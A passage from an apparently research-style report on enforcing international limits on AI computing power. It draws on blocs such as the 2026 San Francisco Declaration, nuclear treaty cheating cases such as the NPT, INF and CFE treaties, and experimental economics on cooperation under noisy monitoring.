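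A shared total works for emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so Germany's surplus can make up for Spain's shortfall. Limits on AI computing power could also use a shared total, but a bloc might stay below it while one member gathered enough chips to train a forbidden model. Restraint by the other fourteen would not offset that. Outsiders would still need to know what each member was doing, so dealing with a bloc would be much less convenient.

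### Outsiders and quarrels between blocs

Some states will belong to neither bloc. India was outside both Cold War alliances when it tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Neither superpower had as much leverage over India as the United States had over South Korea. An AI agreement between two blocs would need another way to deal with such states, and each bloc might suspect the other of using them to host forbidden work.

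Blocs also make each dispute more serious. In 1914 a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia became a war among most of Europe's great powers in about a week, partly because both sides had allies. If thirty states form two blocs of fifteen, and each bloc is liable for its members, an alarm about one company in one small country becomes an accusation against fifteen governments. Even if the evidence is good, the bloc's leader may defend the suspect because backing down would make the whole bloc look weak. Two blocs would have fewer disputes to settle than thirty states, but each dispute could end the agreement.

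### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments took a step towards forming a bloc around the AI supply chain by signing the San Francisco Declaration at a retreat for members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026) repeats an early Financial Times count of nine that left out Singapore.

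The declaration sets out a shared framework for identifying two kinds of assets to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The first is sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The governments also proposed five working groups, on subjects ranging from supply chains to the adoption of AI across the economy.

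The declaration gives its signatories a common position, but not much more. They call protecting these assets "a shared endeavour" and say that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". But the declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national policies, which leaves each government to enforce its own. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. Watching for theft together is also a much smaller commitment than accepting punishment for an ally's breach.

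The group could still become better at sharing information. In August the State Department invited bids for a system to verify cargo by combining shipping records with customs declarations and flagging suspicious shipments. The system would start in Panama and might help catch smuggled AI chips. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed estimated funding of $0, and Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

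The declaration matters to a restraint agreement mainly because it brings together governments that could cut off a suspect's supplies. It does not limit anyone's AI development. Japan and South Korea have signed, and Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the retreat, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would join the following week. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would matter most. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is not among the ten but belongs to the wider Pax Silica group. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts that group at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes that critics have called the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

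China has already treated the declaration as a move against it, though its text does not name China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. If the same governments later cut off China's chips over an alleged breach of an AI limit, Beijing would probably see that as another move against it. A group formed to compete with China would struggle to convince it that a punishment is impartial.

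Some states also belong to more than one group. Singapore signed both this declaration and the Finnish and Norwegian call, so it is unclear which group would speak for it in a dispute or answer for what happened in its data centres.

### A coalition of middle powers

Under a 2025 proposal for preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, middle powers would form a coalition and press all other countries, including the United States and China, to accept limits and inspections. Middle powers are countries with real influence but no chance of winning an AI race. The proposal's premise is that they otherwise have to ally themselves with one of the two superpowers and hope that the winner respects their independence.

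Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import AI services from them. If a non-member went ahead with dangerous AI research, members would respond with stricter export controls, then sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

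The coalition's members would agree in advance on the red lines and the response to each breach, then act together. This is meant to make punishment predictable and to spread any retaliation across the coalition. But the proposal gives the coalition no leader comparable to the United States in its dealings with Taiwan.

The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and India together would just about meet both thresholds. Until then, members could show each other that they were willing to act without yet provoking the superpowers. As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying out would grow too, and eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other.

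Critics of the proposal doubt that the threat would work if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was only two to five years away, since they might accept enormous economic losses to get it first. One supporter finds this doubt reasonable but thinks sanctions could still slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence.

Another objection is that the superpowers could break up the coalition one member at a time. Washington could offer one member better trade terms, or threaten its security, until it left, and then turn to the next. According to the reply, the first version had not addressed this, and members that defect could face very heavy penalties. The reply's other argument is that governments would be hard to tempt if they believed that even the best outcome of an American superintelligence would effectively end their own state.

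The penalties would have the same free-riding problem as trade sanctions. Members already paying to sanction a superpower would have to pay again to punish a former partner, and the superpower could compensate that partner for the damage. Heavy penalties for leaving would also make governments more reluctant to join. The appeal to conviction is more persuasive, but it works only for governments that already fear superintelligence, and a superpower could focus on the least convinced. It might need to win over only one important member, such as the Netherlands, without which the coalition would lose control of the most advanced chip-making machines.

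An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, recommends nearly the opposite strategy. It assumes American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the United States needs allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay ahead of China. It advises those allies to help the United States in return for access to its best AI, and to be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States refuses. The essay also suggests that allies might demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States broke such a deal.

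That plan would give middle powers more influence over the United States, but it would make an American-led bloc harder to discipline. Taiwan gave up its nuclear programme partly because it had no other protector. A government that could credibly threaten to take its chips to China could refuse an American demand to close an illegal data centre. A reader of the essay asked whether middle powers would stay together or each seek a separate relationship with Washington. If they split up, a rival trying to settle a dispute would again have to deal with them one at a time.

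## How the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived cheating by its members

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best evidence that a large agreement can survive a member's cheating. It came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members. At least six have broken their obligations by doing secret nuclear work. One of the six left the treaty and built a bomb, but no other member has left.

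### The bargain

The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* adds that the treaty rests on a "collective-security logic" among the states that gave up the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

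If the IAEA cannot resolve a suspicion, its board of 35 governments can vote that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of the five nuclear powers in the treaty can veto them. A member that wants to leave the treaty must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

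### Five violators, from Iraq to Syria

The table shows how long each of the six states worked in secret. These times are approximate.

| State | Secret work before exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 10 years | Inspections after it lost a war |
| North Korea | 3 years | Routine inspections |
| Libya | 20 years | Foreign intelligence and its own confession |
| South Korea | 4 years (uranium), 22 years (plutonium) | Its own declaration |
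| Syria | 6 years | Foreign intelligence |
| Iran | 18 years | An exiled opposition group, then inspections |

Iraq passed its regular inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors checked the buildings it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors almost unlimited access. In June 1991, they photographed lorries carrying away parts of machines that use magnets to enrich uranium, while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Inspectors then dismantled the programme.

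The other members responded to this failure by improving monitoring. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. Within months, the inspectors discovered the lie by wiping surfaces in its laboratories and analysing the dust, which indicated that it had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that notice one day before the withdrawal took effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

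The 1994 deal to freeze North Korea's plutonium program collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, arguing that only one day remained of the notice period it had suspended in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006 and five more by 2017. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea has kept its weapons. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea still belongs to it.

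Libya bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he was giving up the nuclear weapons programme, and American and British experts removed the most sensitive equipment. He had already been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States, which had long imposed sanctions on Libya, mainly over terrorism. In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its own bombs.

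In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Some of it came close to weapons grade, but a bomb needs tens of kilograms. The country had also separated a little plutonium in 1982. South Korea's government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. Iran, which the board was then pressing hard over undeclared nuclear work, complained of a double standard.

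Syria was building a reactor in the desert, apparently with North Korean help, when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Inspectors visited in 2008 and found traces of processed uranium, but Syria refused them further access. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its board then found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China opposed the finding, and the Security Council took no action.

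### Iran up to December 2026

In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed two secret Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA reported the following year that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and closer inspection, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The sanctions returned in 2025.

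On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined the attack, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Strikes in that war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

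The attacks set back Iran's programme, but the other members also lost most of what they knew about it. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November. Inspectors have not verified Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% since June 2025, although IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks. If Iran enriched it slightly further, the uranium could be enough for up to ten bombs. Just before the first war, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is. Since June 2025 they have inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, most recently in September 2026.

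Each side blames the other for the lack of inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical obstacle and accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador to the IAEA argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Iran has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. A government that expects an enemy to use inspectors' findings to help choose its next targets has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, whether or not it is building a bomb.

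The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a new finding of noncompliance in June 2026 and a vote on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, which passed 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto new sanctions, so the Council is unlikely to act. Later in September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

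Iran is still a member, but its politicians are openly discussing withdrawal. In September, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). A member of parliament's national security committee replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal and that Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, according to the Egyptian outlet Vetogate (2026). On 12 November, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader called a review of withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity", though the supreme leader would have the final say (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). By 23 November, several bills were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision, a senior lawmaker told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Russia and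 China, Iran's main defenders at the IAEA, do not support withdrawal, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026).

If Iran left the treaty, it would be reacting mainly to how other states had treated it. In the models of collective punishment, members resume development because they suspect another member of cheating. In Iran's case, punishment risks driving out the accused state, which could then openly build the weapons others suspected it of building in secret.

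### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members usually meet every five years to review how it is working, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. On 22 May 2026, after a four-week conference, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted that the document criticise Iran. Iran rejected this and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites.

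Viet had produced four drafts, and he joked that his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy", according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. He then proposed a purely procedural agreement on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russia also tried to delete a passage about North Korea's weapons, although it had earlier voted for sanctions over them.

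This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime", but the members' obligations do not depend on the document, and no member stopped observing them because the conference failed. The earlier conferences failed because members disagreed in 2015 about a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 about Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, not because they suspected cheating. The conferences do suggest that members have largely lost the ability to condemn a violator together.

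### Does one bomb lead to another?

In 1963, President Kennedy said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, argues that without the treaty and the institutions around it there might have been 30 or 40.

Kennedy's fear had some basis. The Soviet Union raced to match the United States, China's bomb gave India a reason to want one, and Pakistan built its own after India's 1974 test. But India and Pakistan were outside the treaty. Among its members, the clearest possible case of one country's nuclear program prompting another's is Iran, which began secret enrichment work during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, probably partly because of Iraq's own nuclear ambitions. Even then, Iran was reacting to an enemy that was attacking it, and it would probably have feared an Iraqi bomb just as much without the treaty.

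Philipp Bleek concluded in his 2010 dissertation that one country's acquisition of nuclear weapons rarely leads others to acquire them. Nicholas Miller replied in 2014 that this understates the danger. He argued that China's first test in 1964 did make other governments more interested in a bomb, and that the weapons didn't spread further partly because the United States was frightened enough to intervene. Taiwan, for example, expanded its nuclear programme after the Chinese test and ended it under American pressure.

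One state's bomb seems to increase demand among its rivals, but other states have often stopped those rivals before they finished their own. The low number of nuclear states therefore doesn't show that treaty members are indifferent to each other's cheating. How a violator's rivals responded after it was exposed is better evidence. Japan and South Korea both had advanced nuclear industries when North Korea, their hostile neighbour, first tested a bomb in 2006, but neither built one in the following twenty years. Saudi Arabia has so far only made a threat. In 2018, its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

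### Why the other members stayed

Governments acted against the violator, which, like fining a suspect in the running example, kept one state's breach from releasing the others from their obligations. No member is known to have restarted a weapons programme because it learned that Iraq or Libya had cheated. Iraq is the strongest case, because inspectors dismantled its programme while every other member remained bound by the treaty. But the punishments were often weak or ineffective. North Korea still built a bomb, Syria suffered no UN penalty, and South Korea was only reprimanded. So the members that stayed can't have been relying on cheats being dependably punished.

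Security guarantees explain much better why Japan and South Korea have not built nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend both, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so a North Korean bomb did not leave them exposed. But the United States has to keep them confident in that promise. Polls have found that around 70% of South Koreans want their own bomb, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that the country might build one. Three months later, the United States gave South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the treaty.

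Egypt fits this explanation badly. It has no American nuclear guarantee, and it ratified the treaty in 1981 although its neighbour Israel already had nuclear weapons. It then stayed in while Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran cheated.

Secret weapons programmes also progressed slowly. Iraq had no bomb after ten years of secret work, and Libya was still far from one after twenty. A neighbour that heard of either programme had years to negotiate, impose sanctions or wait for better evidence. North Korea was faster, testing its first bomb less than four years after it withdrew from the treaty, though it had separated plutonium long before. Slow progress can explain why North Korea's neighbours were patient before the test, but not why they have stayed in the treaty since.

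Some governments used force when a suspected cheater got close to being able to build a bomb. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before it could start up. By June 2025, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, and Israel and the United States attacked its enrichment plants. Israel never joined the treaty, but it acted on the kind of fear that members of an AI agreement would have if a rival were months from a breakthrough.

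Another explanation is that the great powers could be patient with cheating. The United States, Russia and China all keep nuclear weapons under the treaty, so a bomb in Libya or North Korea would not take away their ability to retaliate. This fits the response to North Korea, which all three have mostly tried to contain. It fits Iraq less well, since the United States had thousands of warheads in 2003 and still invaded over weapons that Iraq did not have. It also does not by itself explain why states without nuclear weapons stayed in the treaty.

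Finally, most members never wanted a bomb. Only around thirty states have ever seriously explored building one. For the rest, a bomb would be expensive and would damage valuable relationships, and Libya's breach did not change that for a country like Peru. South Africa even dismantled the six bombs it had built and then joined the treaty in 1991. Lack of interest does not explain why Japan and South Korea held back, because both had an obvious reason to want a bomb.

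Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that membership in the treaty was associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, even after they tried to account for the fact that states uninterested in the bomb are more likely to join. This is moderate evidence that the promise itself matters, rather than being irrelevant because the states that signed it did not want the bomb anyway. The evidence is not stronger because a statistical model cannot fully measure how much a government privately wants a bomb.

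Some 180 members barely reacted to the violations, probably mainly because they had little desire for nuclear weapons. Security guarantees and American pressure seem to have mattered more for the few that had a serious reason to react. Cheating has not put a great power at a disadvantage, so it is much harder to say how the treaty would have fared in that case.

### A treaty between two states

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's missile sites until 2001, and after that each side relied on its own intelligence.

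According to American officials, Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s. They said Russia first fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for testing sea-based missiles. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher but kept those flights below 500 kilometres, so each test looked legal to anyone who didn't know that the missiles were the same.

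The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire cruise missiles. The United States tried negotiation and sanctions on Russian companies, then left the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later, it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

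The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had only two members, so violations were easy to attribute. But the United States could not punish Russia by abandoning the limits without ending the whole treaty, because there were no other members to continue it. The United States also wanted to be free to match China, which had many missiles in this range and had never signed. The compliance dispute and competition with China together ended the treaty, and it is hard to say whether either would have done so alone.

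### A treaty among thirty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty had 30 members. They destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons and regularly inspected each other's bases.

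Russia soon exceeded its limits under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe near the Caucasus, where it was fighting in Chechnya. The other members could have called this a breach and stopped complying, but they negotiated with Russia instead and in 1996 agreed on looser limits for that region. This kept the treaty going but also rewarded the violator.

A later dispute went worse. NATO members refused to ratify an updated version of the treaty until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and in December 2007 Russia stopped complying altogether. Most other members kept to their limits and continued to inspect each other. NATO countries waited until 2011 to stop sharing data with Russia, and they did not suspend the treaty until Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, well into its invasion of Ukraine.

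The remaining members continued for 16 years without the state whose army most of them worried about. That was easier because Europe's armies were shrinking anyway, so the limits were little burden on their governments. By the end, the treaty survived mostly among states that had no intention of attacking each other. An AI agreement that lost the United States or China could also survive but be of little use.

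### What carries over to AI

The NPT, the largest of these three agreements, lasted, while the INF Treaty, the smallest, collapsed. This does not show that having more members helps an agreement survive, because the treaties differ in too many other ways, especially in who cheated. The great powers could contain every state that violated the NPT. The violator of the other two treaties was Russia, which was one of the two parties to the INF Treaty and the strongest European state in the conventional-forces treaty.

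The NPT alone offers few cases. Suppose each of the six exposures of cheating had the same independent chance of ending the treaty. At a 10% chance, the treaty would survive all six 53% of the time. At 25%, it would survive 18% of the time, and at about 39%, only 5% of the time. The record is therefore evidence against the view that exposure usually causes collapse, but it is consistent with a substantial risk each time. The exposures were also not really independent, since members strengthened inspections after Iraq, and inspectors may have missed other violators.

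Some of the reasons the treaty survived would also apply to AI. Members could aim their response at a small state that cheats, and many states have no plans to train a frontier model. Guarantees might also work if a leading AI power promised to protect its allies from a rival's secret breakthrough or to share its own AI with them. But a promise to share new AI in an emergency is useful only if the leading power has new AI ready, and the agreement would limit what it could have ready.

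The other reasons apply poorly to AI. A secret training run could take months, while a secret bomb took years, so a rival would have little time to investigate. Demand for AI is far stronger than demand for the bomb, because a better model is useful every day to companies, scientists and armies. Most importantly, the NPT let the strongest states keep their weapons, so they could tolerate a few cheats. An AI limit aimed at frontier models would mainly bind the United States and China, and each would rely on the other's compliance for its security. In that respect it would resemble the INF Treaty more than the NPT, however many small states joined.

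Iran's case also bears on proposals to bomb data centres as a last resort. Air strikes wrecked buildings at known sites, but for a year and a half inspectors have been unable to account for 440 kilograms of uranium. A trained AI model is much easier to hide, since it fits on a few disks and a government can make as many copies as it likes.

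## Experiments on cooperation and punishment under noise

We cannot learn from the history of treaties how the NPT would have fared with twenty members or worse inspectors. In a laboratory, experimenters can change the number of players or the quality of the evidence and keep everything else the same. They usually recruit students to play games like the one between states A and B, and pay them according to their scores. To imitate a relationship with no fixed end, they have a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. A 90% chance of another round gives players the same incentives as a discount factor (δ) of 0.9.

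### Large groups with and without communication

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) set up markets with two to five firms. Each student ran one firm and chose how much to produce, and the students could not communicate. Two-firm markets often held output below the competitive level, which kept prices up. Markets with four or five firms produced at about that level or above it.

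In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran similar markets with 180 subjects. In half of the markets, firms could exchange typed messages before each decision, but their promises were not binding. Profits were highest when a market's total output was 49.5 units, regardless of the number of firms.

| Firms | Output if firms compete | Actual output, no chat | Actual output, chat | Perfect collusion, no chat | Perfect collusion, chat |
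|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 58 | 50 | 23% of rounds | 63% of rounds |
| 4 | 79 | 77 | 48 | Never | 67% of rounds |
| 6 | 85 | 90 | 54 | Never | 49% of rounds |

Only pairs colluded without chat, but with it six firms restricted output almost as well as two. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, though the experiment had only six markets of six firms with chat, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the number of firms. Chat raised profits per firm by 7% with two firms, 54% with four and 133% with six. This fits Garrod and Olczak's explanation that court records contain so few cartels of two because pairs do fairly well without forming one.

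A likely reason the silent groups failed is that players could not be sure the others would cooperate. If each other player has an 80% chance of starting cooperatively, a player with one partner can be fairly confident, but a player with nine partners has only a 13% chance that all of them will. Marta Boczoń and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of uncertainty predicts when silent groups will cooperate, but not the outcome once players have an explicit way to coordinate. Impatience doesn't explain the failures, because six firms can sustain collusion in this kind of market if the chance of another round is at least 0.67, and it never fell below 0.83.

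Two features of the chat experiment favoured large groups. First, every firm saw what each of the others had produced, so it was easy to tell who had cheated. In the six-firm markets, players often referred to individual firms by their identifying letters, probably to reprimand whoever had broken the deal. Second, a firm that overproduced only lowered the price somewhat, which limited the damage to the others. Fonseca and Normann had earlier studied markets where firms set prices and one price cut left all the other firms with nothing. In those markets, collusion broke down as the number of firms grew, even when they could talk. If a secret lead in AI would be decisive, the price-setting markets are the closer comparison.

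Large groups cooperate poorly when players cannot tell who has cheated. In some experiments, players meet a different member of their group each round and see only what that partner does. John Duffy and Jack Ochs (2009) found that fixed pairs learned to cooperate, while groups of six and 14 with changing partners did not. Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni (2013) tested groups of two to 32 people, who had repeated chances to help a stranger at a cost to themselves. People helped roughly 70% of the time in groups of two but less than 30% in groups of 32, although the rewards for cooperation were the same.

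Camera and colleagues then gave the players tokens with no cash value. Players began giving a token to whoever helped them and asking for one before helping others. With tokens, cooperation no longer fell as groups grew. A token shows that its holder has probably helped someone, so nobody needs to know the holder's history. An AI agreement would have to supply such evidence another way, for example through inspection records that every member can see.

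Large groups can cooperate more than small ones when the benefits of cooperation are not divided among the members. In a public-goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund that pays everyone. R. Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams (1994) compared groups of four, ten, 40 and 100. When each dollar contributed paid every member 30 cents, including the contributor, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the groups of four and ten. Contributing a dollar cost an individual 70 cents whatever the size of the group, but it produced $1.20 in total benefits in a group of four and $30 in a group of 100. When each dollar paid every member 75 cents, group size made no clear difference.

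Limiting AI to prevent a global disaster would resemble this game more than a race for a lead in AI would. Players in the game could not get ahead of each other, and their temptation to keep the money did not grow as the group got larger.

### How pairs cope with noise

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how 384 people in Boston's university area played a two-person game with accidental defections. In each round, a player could pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit, but the computer reversed some choices. Players knew how often this happened and when their own choices were reversed, but not when their partner's were. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing.

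With one move in eight reversed, at least one player defected by accident in 23% of rounds even if both always tried to cooperate. If players had stopped cooperating for good after the first defection, cooperation would have lasted only about four rounds on average. Most players were more patient, as the table shows for the version in which the benefit was four times the cost.

| Moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Players who let a first defection pass | Players who resumed cooperation after punishing |
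|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players became more lenient when there was a little noise, so cooperation did not detectably fall. A higher error rate did reduce it. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, no cooperative strategy could be stable at the higher error rate, and cooperation fell to 32%. The folk theorems were therefore a useful guide to when people would cooperate.

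Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated how much each strategy earned against the mix people used. When the benefit was four times the cost and one move in eight went wrong, the best common strategy was to punish only after two defections in a row and then forgive. It earned 29.7 points a game. Never cooperating again after a single defection earned 24.0, and always defecting earned 21.0.

However, players who waited for three bad rounds in a row before permanently ending cooperation earned 29.2, almost as much as the forgiving players. So harsh punishment reduced earnings only slightly when players required strong evidence before using it. This fits the theoretical case for rare, severe punishments better than a general case for mild ones.

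FORRT's database of replications records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016.

A player who knows that a lenient partner will ignore any isolated defection can defect every other round without being punished. Hardly anyone in the experiment took advantage of this, but governments would have longer to think about it. Suppose members of an AI agreement punished a state only after alarms in two consecutive years. With the running example's error rates, an innocent state would have a 0.04% chance of two false alarms in a given pair of years, and inspectors would catch 69% of states that cheated in both years. But a state that cheated for one year and then stopped would almost never be punished.

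In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) gave players evidence closer to Green and Porter's market price. After each round, both players saw the same number. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had, with random error around each average. A low number therefore suggested that someone had defected, but it did not show who. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing.

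The table compares the players' average payoffs with the most that two rational, selfish players could sustain in theory if they behaved alike. Payoffs run from 0 if both always defect to 1 if both always cooperate.

| Size of the random error (standard deviation) | Theoretical maximum | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.47 |
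| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |

Cooperation fell as noise increased, but much less than theory predicts. Players did worse than the theoretical maximum when noise was low and better than it when noise was high, so some players in the high-noise games could have earned more by cheating and either chose not to or didn't notice. Some of this goodwill didn't depend on evidence about what a partner had done. In a control version where players met a new partner every round, and so couldn't punish anyone, cooperation still averaged 0.42. A government negotiating over AI should probably not count on the same goodwill from its rival.

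The gap between the treatments widened as players played more games. They came to cooperate more when the evidence was good enough for cooperation to be stable in theory, and less when it wasn't.

Private signals did surprisingly little damage to cooperation. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three kinds of evidence with 206 subjects. In the first version, players saw what their partner had done. In the other two, the signal about each player was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in the second version, while in the third each privately saw only the signal about the other.

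In the last four games, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with perfect evidence, 58% with noisy public evidence and 46% with noisy private evidence. In theory, cooperation with noisy private evidence requires very intricate strategies, so Aoyagi and colleagues had good reason to expect less of it. Players seem to have kept cooperating by giving each other the benefit of the doubt. In the published version of the study, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the harm from noise.

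The result is encouraging for the United States and China, but it doesn't carry over easily to a large agreement. With two players, someone who sees a real defection at least knows who did it. The groups of strangers also relied on private evidence, and their cooperation collapsed even though each player saw exactly what their partner had done.

### How often to review the evidence

Collecting several noisy signals before reacting, as in Compte's scheme of delayed reports, reduces mistakes but slows the response. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) tested this trade-off in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, using markets with two firms that saw only a noisy price.

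Overproducing by one unit lowered the expected price by 1, while random shocks to the price had a standard deviation of 1.3. Depending on the version, firms could change their output every period, every second period or every third. Averaging two prices reduces this standard deviation to about 0.9, and averaging three reduces it to about 0.75, but a cheater can then profit for two or three periods before the other firm can respond. In theory, collusion was possible in this market only if firms could change their output every second period.

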